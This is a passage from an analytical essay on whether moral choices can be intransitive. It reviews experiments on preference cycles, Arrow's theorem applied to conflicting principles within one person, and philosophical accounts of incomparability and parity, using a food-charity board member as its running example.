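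The method can detect large violations. Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to an earlier study of 12 birds and found four significant violations. But unstable choices can still be transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with damage to part of the frontal lobe who chose 15 times between each of ten pairs in three categories: art, brands and gambles. Their choices varied, but all of them fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

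Psychologists still disagree about whether choices between gambles are intransitive. *Risky decision making* lists three later attempts that did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and fitted a simplified version of his attribute-by-attribute model to each person's choices. The model fitted most people very well, and many violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way it predicted. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sufficient evidence. A violation of weak stochastic transitivity in a predicted direction supports Tversky's mechanism, but it does not rule out the possibility that a person switches between rankings, for example by attending to the prize on some trials and the chance of winning on others.

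### What happens with moral choices

This would matter less to designers if moral choices were steadier than choices between gambles. The most direct evidence is in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which describes itself as the first mathematically correct test of transitivity for moral preferences. It compares three models for each of 28 people. The first treats a person's choices as a single fixed ranking plus noise. The second is the same but allows only a little noise. The third assumes that the ranking is uncertain but that every ranking the person might use is transitive.

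The choices of all 28 people were consistent with a noisy single ranking, and also with an uncertain ranking. The version with tight limits on noise did poorly. So nobody showed a cycle that these models could not explain, but people were also far from applying one ranking steadily. Bayesian model comparison, which favors models whose narrow predictions turn out right, gave more support to uncertain rankings.

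The difference between the two successful models matters for a decision rule. If a person has one ranking and answers noisily, repeating the questions and taking her majority answers will recover it. If she moves between rankings, her majority answers blend several views into one that she may never hold. The rule doesn't need to tolerate cycles in either case.

However, a sample of 28 is small. Even if the test caught every person with a real cycle, finding none among 28 randomly chosen people would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with up to about 10 per cent of the population having one.

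Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, used a different method and many more participants (1,745). Participants considered a war that one country is certain to win, where bombing civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Each participant answered 21 versions with different numbers of people at risk, and the same 21 with one change to the story, so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Half the participants saw the changed story first. Most versions offered compromises between sparing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers, and 71 per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once.

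Consistency here meant satisfying the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to check whether a series of choices could come from maximizing one fixed function. In one of the 21 versions, for example, a participant's options include saving six million soldiers and sparing no civilians, or saving four million soldiers and sparing one million civilians. If she chooses the first, she judges it at least as right as the second, and therefore better than saving only three million soldiers and sparing one million civilians. In another version, she can save seven million soldiers and spare no civilians, or save three million and spare one million. If she now chooses to save three million, she contradicts herself, because she has ranked that outcome at least as high as saving seven million soldiers, and therefore above saving six million. The axiom also rules out contradictions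 that pass through longer chains of choices.

Participants could have committed up to 152 violations per story. Between 71 and 78 per cent committed none, depending on the story, compared with 1 per cent of simulated participants who answered at random. Simulated participants who responded to the numbers as real people did on average, but had no ranking of their own, committed a median of 45 violations.

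When neither group had any choice about the war, about three in ten participants spared all the civilians every time or saved all the soldiers every time, so their choices could not violate the axiom. Without these participants, the share with no violations falls from 71 per cent to nearly 60. That is still far above chance, and is good evidence that people can balance two moral values consistently.

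The war dilemma study is weaker evidence about cycles among kidney patients. Its dilemma had only two goods, both measured in lives, and participants could choose a point between the extremes. A kidney must go to one patient or the other, and the patients differ in attributes that have no common unit. With two goods and straight-line trade-offs, a cycle of three or more choices cannot occur unless two of the choices directly contradict each other, a result that goes back to the economist Hugh Rose in 1958. The design therefore could not have isolated the kind of cycle that appears only when someone compares three options. Participants also answered each version only once per story, so the study cannot show how stable their answers were from week to week.

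Health rationing at first seems to show the opposite. In *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Luptáková (2025) asked a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom to choose between a group of patients with very large health burdens and an equal or larger group with smaller burdens. When the groups were equal in size, 44 per cent of respondents did not always prioritise the worse-off group. Most of the others rejected unlimited aggregation, the principle that enough very small burdens can outweigh a very large one.

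These respondents were inconsistent with the principles that health systems commonly use. Guzmán and colleagues instead tested whether each person's choices were consistent with one another. The two studies do not conflict, because someone who rejects unlimited aggregation may still have a transitive ranking of her own. Luptáková calls the mismatch she measured case-principle inconsistency, and she leaves consistency between cases to further research.

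Limits on aggregation could lead to a cycle, though. Suppose a respondent thinks that a thousand moderate burdens outweigh one very large burden, and that a million minor burdens outweigh the thousand moderate ones, but that no number of minor burdens outweighs the very large one. Her three judgments form a cycle, and she might stand by each of them however often a researcher asked. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same person to make all three comparisons repeatedly.

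*Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports a further kind of inconsistency, in which moral judgments can fully reverse from one task to another. A person whose pairwise choices are perfectly transitive may therefore rank the same options differently when asked in another way. Tests of transitivity cannot detect this, because they compare answers to questions of the same form.

### How many repetitions a test needs

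None of these studies demonstrates a moral cycle that remains after accounting for noise and changing rankings. The evidence for such cycles is weak, but there is also little evidence against them, because only the 28-person study tested moral choices with models that distinguish cycles from noise and changing rankings. Tversky's mechanism is also a specific reason to expect cycles among patients whose attributes are closely spaced, which a random set of pairs may well miss.

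A single round of answers cannot show whether a person's moral choices are intransitive or only noisy. The number of rounds needed depends on how firmly the person holds the cyclic view. If she gives each answer in the loop with the same probability, a researcher can use the triangle inequality to calculate how many answers per pair are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the cycle. The calculation assumes independent answers, a loop chosen in advance, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

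| Probability of each answer in the loop | Sum of the three probabilities | Answers needed per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 2.58 | about 11 |
| 80% | 2.40 | about 23 |
| 75% | 2.25 | about 60 |
| 70% | 2.10 | about 400 |
| 60% | 1.80 | no number is enough |

The top row matches the stability of people's answers to hard kidney pairs in the second survey by Boerstler and colleagues. If someone held a cyclic view as steadily as those participants held their usual answers, a dozen repetitions would be enough to detect it. A slightly less steady person would need about 20, the number used by Tversky and later by Regenwetter and colleagues. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test detects 76.6 per cent of violations with 20 repetitions and five options, but that is an average over violations of every size, and mild ones are much harder to detect.

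Weak stochastic transitivity needs care when people have no clear preference. Someone who answers by tossing a coin, 20 times per pair, will show a majority loop among three options about 14 per cent of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore advise against forced choices in tests of transitivity and suggest letting people say they are indifferent.

Testing every pair soon becomes impractical. The eight patient profiles in the study by Freedman and colleagues make 28 pairs, so 20 repetitions would take 560 questions per person. Following Tversky's second experiment and looking for a cycle where one is likely takes fewer questions. A researcher could first estimate how large a difference in waiting time each participant ignores, and then construct three patients so that the shortest and longest waits differ by more than that amount, but each differs from the middle one by less. Asking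 about those three pairs 20 times each takes 60 questions, as many as one session of the repeated kidney surveys. The researcher would have to spread them over several sessions and mix them with other pairs, because a participant who remembers her earlier answers may repeat them.

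## Can several consistent principles give one person a cycle?

A person who holds several principles can produce a cycle even if each principle ranks the options consistently and there are no slips, changes of mind or ignored differences. The invented board member of the food charity is an example. By her measures, proportionality (weight 0.40) ranks the three rules A, B, C, egalitarianism (0.35) ranks them B, C, A, and equal treatment (0.25) ranks them C, A, B. Suppose that instead of adding up scores, she compares two rules at a time and prefers the one favoured by principles with the greater total weight. A beats B by 0.65 to 0.35, because proportionality and equal treatment favour it. B beats C by 0.75 to 0.25, because proportionality and egalitarianism favour it. C beats A by 0.60 to 0.40, because egalitarianism and equal treatment favour it. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and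 C to A.

The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern in majority voting in the eighteenth century. If three voters have the rankings above, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Here, three principles held by one person take the place of the voters.

Different weights would remove the cycle only if one principle had at least half of the total. A beats B as long as egalitarianism, the only principle that favors B, weighs less than one half. Likewise, B beats C as long as equal treatment weighs less than one half, and C beats A as long as proportionality does. So she has a cycle whenever all three weights are below one half, even if they are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A principle with exactly half the weight produces a tie on one pair, and a principle with more than half decides every pair alone.

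Adding up scores always removes the cycle, because the three totals can be ranked. With the scores used earlier, the totals were 0.57 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.37 for C, which reverses two of her three verdicts. Two principles favour A over B, but only by 0.10 and 0.17 after weighting, while egalitarianism favours B by 0.35. Counting principles favours A because it ignores the size of these advantages, whereas adding scores includes it and favours B.

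This works only if the scores stay the same from one pair to the next. If she rescaled them for each pair, the rule a principle favours would get that principle's full weight, and the cycle would return. A survey that shows two options at a time may encourage this rescaling, since it gives people nothing else to compare the differences with.

A cycle also means that the order of the questions can determine the result. If the board member compares two of the rules and then compares the winner with the third, she ends up with the third. Starting with A and B leads her to C, starting with B and C leads her to A, and starting with C and A leads her to B.

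### Choosing a marriage partner

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) tested whether people produce such cycles by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Ranking the partners by intelligence, by looks and by wealth therefore gives the same circular pattern as ranking the charity's rules by the three principles.

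Seventeen students gave cyclic answers, all in the same direction. They preferred the first partner to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time choosing the one who was better on two of the three attributes.

The number of cycles is not evidence by itself, because 62 people tossing coins would produce 15 or 16 on average. Coin tosses would produce both directions equally often, but the students' uneven preferences could explain why their cycles all ran the same way. Of the 62 students, 57 preferred the second partner to the third, and the reverse cycle requires the opposite answer. The students also preferred the first partner to the second by 39 to 23, and the third to the first by 33 to 29. If every student had answered each question independently with these probabilities, there would have been about 19 cycles in the observed direction and one in reverse.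 May's result is therefore what we would expect if some students counted attributes, but it would also fit students who had no firm ranking and wavered.

May concluded that utility theory cannot represent people's preferences, even approximately, in many economic situations. Three questions per student are weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as 45 of the 62 students gave transitive answers to options designed to produce a cycle. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports a later experiment in which people chose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. Overall, four transitive models explained the choices better than four models that allow intransitive preferences.

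### Arrow's theorem with principles as voters

Counting principles is only one way to combine them. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about every procedure that turns several rankings into one. His rankings belonged to voters, but Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to the criteria by which scientists choose between theories, and principles can take the same place. The procedure receives a ranking of the options from each principle and must return a complete and transitive overall ranking. Arrow imposed four conditions:

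- Unrestricted domain: the procedure gives an overall ranking for every possible combination of rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if every principle ranks one rule above another, the overall ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of A and B depends only on how the principles rank A and B, so their rankings of C make no difference.
- Non-dictatorship: no principle gets its way on every pair where it has a strict preference, regardless of the others.

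If there are at least three options, no procedure can meet all four conditions.

The board member's cycle helps explain why. Leaving ties aside, she can avoid it only by letting one principle prevail over the other two on at least one pair. Suppose she ranks B above A because egalitarianism does. Independence requires her to do the same whenever the principles divide in this way over A and B. Now suppose egalitarianism ranks the rules B, A, C, while the other two principles both put A first. She still ranks B above A, and she ranks A above C because all three principles do. Transitivity then requires her to rank B above C. This argument holds however the other two principles rank B and C, so egalitarianism alone must decide that pair. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that egalitarianism decides all of them.

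A person who wants a consistent ranking must therefore give up one of the conditions. Weak Pareto is a poor one to drop, because without it she might choose a rule that is worse than another by all her principles.

Giving up non-dictatorship means that one principle always takes priority. The others can still break ties, as patients' scores do in the kidney exchange. The resulting choices are consistent but can be extreme. If proportionality always came first, the smallest improvement in the districts' shares would justify any loss to the worst-off recipient. Okasha raises a similar problem in science, where someone who always prefers the theory that best fits the data will sometimes choose one that fits the errors in the data.

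A person can also avoid the theorem's conclusion if some combinations of rankings never occur. The charity's rules lie along a line from an even split through 60–40 to 70–30. If every principle had a best point on this line and ranked rules lower the further they were from it, the middle rule would never come last, and comparing rules by counting the principles that favour each could not produce a cycle. Proportionality and egalitarianism fit this pattern, but equal treatment ranks the middle rule, B, last. If it had ranked the rules C, B, A instead, the board member would have had the consistent ranking B, C, A. Whether a person can rely on such a restriction depends on her principles and the available options.

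### Comparing strengths

The remaining way out is to use more information than rankings. Okasha takes this idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Arrow's procedure doesn't include how strongly voters prefer one option to another and can't compare one voter's gains with another's.

Information about strength within each principle is not enough to compare strength across principles. Suppose the board member knows that, under egalitarianism, the step from A to B is three times as large as the step from A to C, and has similar information for the other principles. She still can't say whether B's advantage under egalitarianism is larger than A's advantage under proportionality. The scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because dropping C reverses the order of A and B, which violates independence. She can avoid that violation and still add the scores if she fixes the scale in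 advance, for example by deciding how many monthly deliveries are worth one percentage point of equal treatment, but she then has to compare the principles directly.

Okasha describes a weaker kind of comparison that is also sufficient. If every measure has a natural zero and no negative values, a person can compare percentage changes, and one way to do this is to multiply the measures together. The board member could use the smaller district's share of the food as her measure of proportionality, with the worst-off recipient's deliveries and the share of matched cases decided alike as her other two. The products are:

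- A: 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45
- B: 0.4 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.12
- C: 0.3 × 2 × 1.0 = 0.60

Counting deliveries by the year would multiply all three results by 12 and leave their order unchanged. She has still made a moral judgment, because under this method, doubling the deliveries to the worst-off recipient exactly makes up for halving the smaller district's share.

The product ranks the rules B, C, A, while the weighted sum ranked them B, A, C. Both are consistent, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Okasha makes the same point about science. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can weigh accuracy, simplicity and other criteria in many reasonable ways, and that no neutral method can select the right one. Arrow's theorem seems to leave no acceptable method, but once scientists can compare strengths across criteria, many methods become acceptable and Kuhn's problem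 of how to choose among them returns.

### Is one mind like an electorate?

In a 1986 essay named after Goethe's Faust, who complains of having two souls, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single decision-maker. Two principles with complete rankings cannot produce a cycle under majority counting, because either one outweighs the other on every pair or they tie whenever they disagree.

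Two principles are enough to produce a cycle, however, if they leave some pairs unranked. Binder (2014) proves this with four options in *Plural identities and preference formation*. Suppose one principle ranks A above B and C above D, while the other ranks B above C and D above A, and neither ranks any other pair. A person who follows whichever principle ranks a pair prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Binder also gives a condition that makes a consistent overall ranking possible: whenever one principle ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, some principle must rank A above C.

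Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, describes the common assumption that a person's choices accurately reflect her underlying values. If a person is like an electorate, with values that conflict as voters' preferences do, that assumption needs a defence.

Susan Hurley objected in 1985 that Arrow's conditions do not suit a single person. As Binder explains, the objection rests on supervenience, the idea that the facts about the options determine how good they are. Voters can change their minds about a candidate who stays the same. But egalitarianism ranks B above A because the worst-off recipient gets four deliveries under B and one under A, and this ranking cannot reverse unless those numbers change. The proof above relied on what the board member would do if her principles ranked the same three rules differently, but on Hurley's view, a different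 ranking would require different rules.

One reply is to vary the rules and keep the principles fixed. A charity could consider hundreds of rules, and for each pattern of rankings the proof requires, there might be three rules that the principles rank that way. The theorem would then need the stronger condition that the board member reach the same verdict whenever the principles divide in the same way, whichever rules are involved. Binder notes that Hurley finds a similar conflict with supervenience in versions of the theorem that use only one set of rankings. The stronger condition seems unreasonable for a person. The board member might let egalitarianism prevail when the worst-off recipient gets four deliveries instead of one, but not when the recipient gets two instead of one. The principles divide in the same way in both cases, but she can take the different facts into account.

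The analogy is also doubtful for a more direct reason. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, because each exists in a separate mind. This objection does not apply to the board member, who holds all her principles in one mind. She may be able to tell that a large gain for the worst-off matters more to her than a slight departure from the target shares.

She may still be unable to compare some gains with some losses. Many participants in the kidney interviews described earlier could say which attributes counted for more, but could not give weights. Okasha also finds it hard to see how anyone could judge whether one theory's advantage in simplicity is larger than another's advantage in accuracy. His clearest case of a successful comparison is Bayesian reasoning, where scientists multiply a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence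 if the theory is true. Both numbers are probabilities, so they share a scale, but principles of fairness have no ready-made common scale.

Philosophers still disagree about how much the theorem shows. Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, is not persuaded that information about strengths lets scientists avoid the difficulty, and Okasha has defended the analogy in a reply to his critics. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that the difficulty is a lack of information but disagrees about which information is missing. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes that scientists judge theories on every criterion in the same qualitative terms. The board member could similarly rate each rule as good, acceptable or poor on each principle, which would be easier than giving exact weights. Boyer-Kassem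 (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, continues this line of work.

If a person can only rank options under each principle, the analogy with voting is close, and Arrow's theorem is a real obstacle to combining her principles. The obstacle shrinks the better she can compare how strongly each principle favors one option over another. The theorem therefore shows that a designer who collects only rankings lacks the information needed to combine them well, but it doesn't show that people with several principles must be inconsistent.

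### Could the cycle be correct?

One rule might really be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. If so, the board member's cycle need not be a defect in how she combines her principles. Most philosophers reject the idea that "better than" can form a cycle. The philosopher Larry Temkin traces the belief that "better than" is transitive to the idea that an option's value depends only on its own features, not on what we compare it with.

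Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, argues that fixed values guarantee transitivity only if they also reduce to a single number or combine in some way that has the same effect. He imagines three philosophers whose work has fixed scores for depth, elegance and funniness. Dina has 10, 0 and 1, Ellie has 5, 2 and 0, and Fumi has 0, 1 and 2. Adding the scores ranks Dina first (11), Ellie second (7) and Fumi third (3). But Dina beats Ellie on two of the three dimensions, Ellie beats Fumi on two, and Fumi beats Dina on two. If being better on most dimensions makes someone's work better overall, there is a cycle, even though the scores are the same in every comparison.

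Muñoz does not think majority counting is a plausible account of value. It would rank Fumi above Dina even if Dina's lead in depth were a million times larger. If the board member's cycle depends on counting principles while ignoring the size of such leads, she has good reason to reconsider it.

Other ways of combining dimensions are harder to dismiss. Temkin described three options for heating his house: no fireplace, a modest one for $800 and a better one for $1,100. The better fireplace seems worth the extra $300, and the modest one seems worth $800, but $1,100 seems too much to spend on a fireplace. Muñoz explains this cycle with two fixed dimensions, cost and comfort. A large difference in cost determines which option is better, but comfort can determine it when the difference in cost is small. This has the same structure as Tversky's rule for ignoring small differences, but it is a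 claim about which option is better, so nobody needs to have failed to notice or measure a difference.

Another of Muñoz's examples involves people who exist in only some of the outcomes. In outcome A, Alan has a well-being of 10 and Chico has 5. In B, Alan has 5 and Betty has 20, and in C, Betty has 5 and Chico has 20. Suppose one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, ignoring anyone who exists in only one of the two. Then A is better than B because Alan is better off, B is better than C because Betty is better off, and C is better than A because Chico is better off. Each comparison uses a single person's well-being, much as Binder's cycle uses one principle at a time.

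These examples show that a cycle can follow from a stable set of values, but they don't show that the values are right. The usual objection is that someone with cyclic preferences could keep paying to switch between the same options. A charity using rule C would pay a small fee to switch to B, another to switch to A, and a third to return to C. Each change would look like an improvement, but the charity would end up with its original rule and less money. A board member who foresaw this might revise her views, or she might keep them and refuse to switch again. Either way, treating her answers as random errors would misrepresent her reasons.

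### What to look for in the answers

If the board member picks from each pair the rule that ranks higher under more of her principles, her cycles should keep running in the same direction. A researcher can predict that direction before asking for any pairwise choices by having her rank the rules separately under each principle.

The Bradley-Terry model makes a different prediction. If the three rules have scores $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ and the answers are independent, the probability of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A is

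$$\frac{p_A\,p_B\,p_C}{(p_A+p_B)(p_B+p_C)(p_C+p_A)}.$$

The reverse cycle has the same probability, because reversing all three choices only reorders the scores in the numerator. Whatever the scores, the two cycles should appear equally often, each in at most one round in eight.

Other kinds of error can favour one direction. The table below compares three imaginary people who answer each pair once per round. Two of them depart from their usual answer on a random 14 per cent of questions, which is about the rate on the hard kidney pairs.

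| How the person answers | A over B, B over C, C over A | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 12.5% of rounds | 12.5% |
| Ranks the rules A, B, C, with slips | 10.4% | 1.7% |
| Counts principles, with slips | 63.6% | 0.3% |

Even the person with a fixed ranking produces one cycle about six times as often as the other, so a researcher cannot tell from direction alone whether a cycle comes from slips. The researcher also needs to know how often the cycle returns, which May's single round could not show. Tucker (1972), in *An Investigation of Intransitive Choice Behavior*, gave people the same five questionnaires on two occasions to look for cycles that stayed the same. Two rounds give more evidence than one, but a person who slips could still repeat a cycle by chance.

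Cycles with a consistent direction occur outside moral choice. In *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, Starmer, Loomes and Sugden (1991) designed an experiment to exclude several other explanations for apparent intransitivity, such as differences between choosing an option and putting a price on it, and still found systematic violations of transitivity.

Such a pattern would be evidence against random error, but it would not prove that people count principles, because Tversky's rule also produces cycles in a fixed direction. A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the size of the differences while keeping every principle's ranking the same. For example, rule B could give the worst-off recipient forty deliveries a month instead of four. Someone who only counts principles would still prefer A to B, while someone who considers the size of the difference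 might switch to B.

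## Are the principles incommensurable, or is the person unsure?

The board member's weights were an assumption. If she can't say how much egalitarianism matters compared with equal treatment, she may also be unable to say whether rule A or rule B is better. Perhaps she thinks they are equally good, in which case a designer could toss a coin and lose nothing. The small-improvement argument gives a reason to doubt that she thinks they are equally good.

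*Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, sets out the version by the philosopher Ruth Chang. *Parity of Value* (2007) lists these steps, here slightly simplified:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo.
2. A slightly improved Mozart would be more creative than Mozart.
3. The improved Mozart would still not be more creative than Michelangelo.
4. Therefore, Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative either.

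The last step relies on the unstated principle that if two things are exactly equal, anything better than one is also better than the other, just as one extra gram tips a balanced pair of scales. The improved Mozart is not better than the alternative, so the original Mozart and the alternative were not exactly equal.

Besides the creativity example, Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* mentions a choice between careers in accounting and skydiving, and a comparison between the duty to keep promises and the requirement to avoid causing unnecessary pain.

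The same argument applies to the charity. Suppose the board member can't say whether A or B is better. The charity then finds a way to give the worst-off recipient under rule A three or four more deliveries a year, with no other changes. She prefers this improved rule, A+, to A, but she still can't say whether A+ is better than B. So she did not consider A and B equally good.

Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Many philosophers call such options incommensurable, but that word is more useful for values that have no common measure. The difference matters because a person whose principles are incommensurable can still rank many options.

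### Several weightings at once

Decision theorists can represent an incomplete ranking with a set of weightings instead of a single one. The set $W$ contains every weighting that the person regards as admissible. If $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the scores of rules X and Y on principle $k$, then X is better than Y only if it has the higher total under all of them:

$$X \succ Y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \sum_k w_k x_k > \sum_k w_k y_k \ \text{ for every } w \in W.$$

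The mathematician Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent any incomplete ranking of lotteries that satisfies the other standard axioms. In the charity example, each weighting corresponds to one utility function.

Suppose the board member finds two weightings equally defensible. Both give proportionality a weight of 0.40, but they divide the remaining weight differently between egalitarianism and equal treatment. Rule A+ raises A's egalitarian score from 0 to 0.1.

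| Weights for proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment | A | A+ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

B beats A under the first weighting and A beats B under the second, so she doesn't rank one above the other. A+ beats A under both weightings but still loses to B under the first. She does rank both A and B above C, because they beat it under both weightings. Adding all the weightings in between would change none of this, because the totals change in a straight line from one weighting to the other, so a rule that wins at both ends also wins everywhere between them.

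A large enough change to A does decide the choice. If the worst-off recipient gets more than about 1.7 deliveries a month under A, instead of one, A beats B under both weightings. B beats A under both if A's rate of equal treatment falls from 90 per cent to below 77.5 per cent. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a similar range in an example of Aumann's. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability at which the two are equally good, because she may have no preference between them across a range of probabilities.

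### An undecided pair is not a tie

Unlike incomparability, equality is transitive, so if A is as good as B and B is as good as A+, then A is as good as A+. The board member can't rank A against B or B against A+, but she easily ranks A+ above A.

A researcher who records each undecided pair as a tie will therefore find a contradiction in the respondent's answers. The two ties imply that A and A+ are equally good, but the respondent said that A+ is better. The contradiction comes from recording the pairs as ties, because the respondent never said that either pair was equal.

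Forced choices lead to the same problem. Suppose she picks at random when she can't decide, so that she chooses A over B half the time, B over A+ half the time, and A+ over A every time. Weak stochastic transitivity would require her to choose A over A+ at least half the time, and she never does, so a researcher who relied on this test would call her intransitive. But her choices satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, the highest sum it allows. She could produce these answers by using each of her two weightings half the time, and both of them rank the rules transitively.

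A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these answers would also imply preferences she doesn't have. The best fit predicts that she chooses A+ over B, and B over A, each 68 per cent of the time, although she was evenly split on both pairs. It also understates her one firm preference, predicting that she chooses A+ over A only 82 per cent of the time.

### What do the weightings stand for?

The mathematics doesn't explain why a person has more than one weighting. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether there is a right answer for her to find.

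Joseph Raz held that some options are incomparable. Gustafsson notes that in the mid-1980s Raz used a test much like the small-improvement argument as the "mark of incommensurability". On this view, there is no fact about whether A or B is better. Its main attraction is that it lets us take people's judgments at face value. If someone understands both rules thoroughly and still denies that either is better or that they are equal, Raz doesn't have to claim that she has missed something. The main objection is that she can't establish the argument's first and third steps by observation, because one rule may be better even if neither seems better to her.

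Chang accepts that Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative and that neither is more creative than the other, but she argues that they can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She starts with Talentlessi, an imaginary composer so bad that Michelangelo is clearly more creative. Talentlessi could be improved in many tiny steps until he is as good as Mozart. Michelangelo was comparable with him at the start, and it seems that no tiny improvement in one respect could make two artists incomparable, so Michelangelo must also be comparable with Mozart. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between them, she concludes that there must be a fourth.

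This reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) argues that if "comparable" is a vague word, Chang's argument is probably a version of this paradox. If the word is precise, comparability may end at an exact point, and assuming otherwise begs the question. The charity's two weightings produce such a point. As A's rate of equal treatment rises from 70 per cent, B is better until the rate reaches 77.5 per cent, when the two rules become unranked. Anyone who uses this model must either accept that a tiny step can end comparability or agree with Chang that the unranked rules are still comparable.

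John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness in the phrase "better overall", which each weighting makes exact in a different way. On a common theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds on every way of making it exact, so it is true that A is better than C, but neither true nor false that A is better than B. The small-improvement argument then fails, because its first and third steps are not definitely true. Every weighting ranks A and B in some way, so Broome, unlike Raz, holds that one is better or they are equal, even though nothing determines which.

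Broome supports this view with the collapsing principle. *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (Gustafsson, 2018) states it as follows: if it is false that *y* is more *F* than *x*, and not false that *x* is more *F* than *y*, then it is true that *x* is more *F* than *y*. Suppose that B starts out clearly better than A, and that as A gradually improves, the two rules become incomparable. If the boundary of the incomparable zone is vague, then at that boundary it is false that A is better, and neither true nor false that B is better. But the principle implies that it is true that B is better, which is a contradiction, so the boundary can't be vague. Since a perfectly sharp boundary also seems unlikely, vagueness appears to leave no room for incomparability.

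Several philosophers reject the collapsing principle. In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson argues that it leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases and is useless otherwise. Gustafsson thinks it can avoid the contradiction but is still implausible. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Wlodek Rabinowicz builds a model in which some options are incomparable and some comparisons are vague.

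Broome's conclusion may hold without his principle, though. In *Incommensurability as vagueness*, Elson (2017) argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases without that principle. Chang raises a harder objection to the vagueness view, which is that hard comparisons leave a "resolutional remainder". If a man is borderline bald, we can simply decide to call him bald, and nothing is left to argue about. If the charity's board decided in the same way to use the first weighting, B would win, but its members could still reasonably ask whether B is the better rule.

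The fourth explanation is ignorance. Either one rule is better or the two are equal, but the board member doesn't know which. This is certainly true of some hard choices, such as those where participants in the kidney interviews wanted more information. Ignorance also explains the small-improvement pattern, because someone who doesn't know which of two rules is far better has little reason to think a few more deliveries would change the answer.

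Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, denies that her cases are like this. The board member helps to show why, since she already knows every measurement in the example. If she lacks any knowledge, it is of the right weights, and it is unclear how she could acquire it.

Ignorance also doesn't fully explain why she can't choose. Suppose she is two thirds confident in the first weighting and one third confident in the second, and averages each rule's totals accordingly. A and B then tie at 0.60, and A+ beats B by 0.63 to 0.60. The small improvement is enough for her to pick A+ over B, even though she still doesn't know which is really better. To stay undecided, she must either have no definite level of confidence in each weighting or refuse to average the totals.

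### More than one permissible preference

In *Value relations* (2008), Rabinowicz analyses value in terms of the preferences that reason permits. A is better than C if every permissible ranking puts A higher. A and B are on a par if it is permissible to prefer A to B and also permissible to prefer B to A. Two board members could then each have a complete ranking and disagree about A and B without either being mistaken.

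Rabinowicz's account improves on a proposal by Joshua Gert, who compared the range of permissible preference strengths for each option. Under the charity's two weightings, A's total runs from 0.57 to 0.67, and A+'s from 0.60 to 0.69. Because these ranges overlap, comparing them doesn't establish that A+ is better than A, even though A+ scores higher under each weighting. Rabinowicz avoids this problem by comparing the options within each ranking and keeping only the verdicts that all the rankings share.

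Rabinowicz (2012), in *Value relations revisited*, acknowledged several objections to his original model and reinterpreted its notion of preference to answer them. A designer would also need someone to decide which weightings are permissible. If the board allowed every weighting, one rule would be better than another only if it did better on every principle, and A, B and C would all be unranked.

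### Can an undecided person be exploited?

Some philosophers think nobody should have an incomplete ranking. Their argument is a money pump, like the one in which a charity with cyclic preferences kept paying to change rules. Gustafsson gives a version for people who are merely undecided.

In the simplest sequence, the charity starts with A+, and the board member agrees to replace it with B, which she doesn't consider worse. She then agrees to replace B with A, which she doesn't consider worse than B. The charity ends up with A, which is worse than A+ under both weightings.

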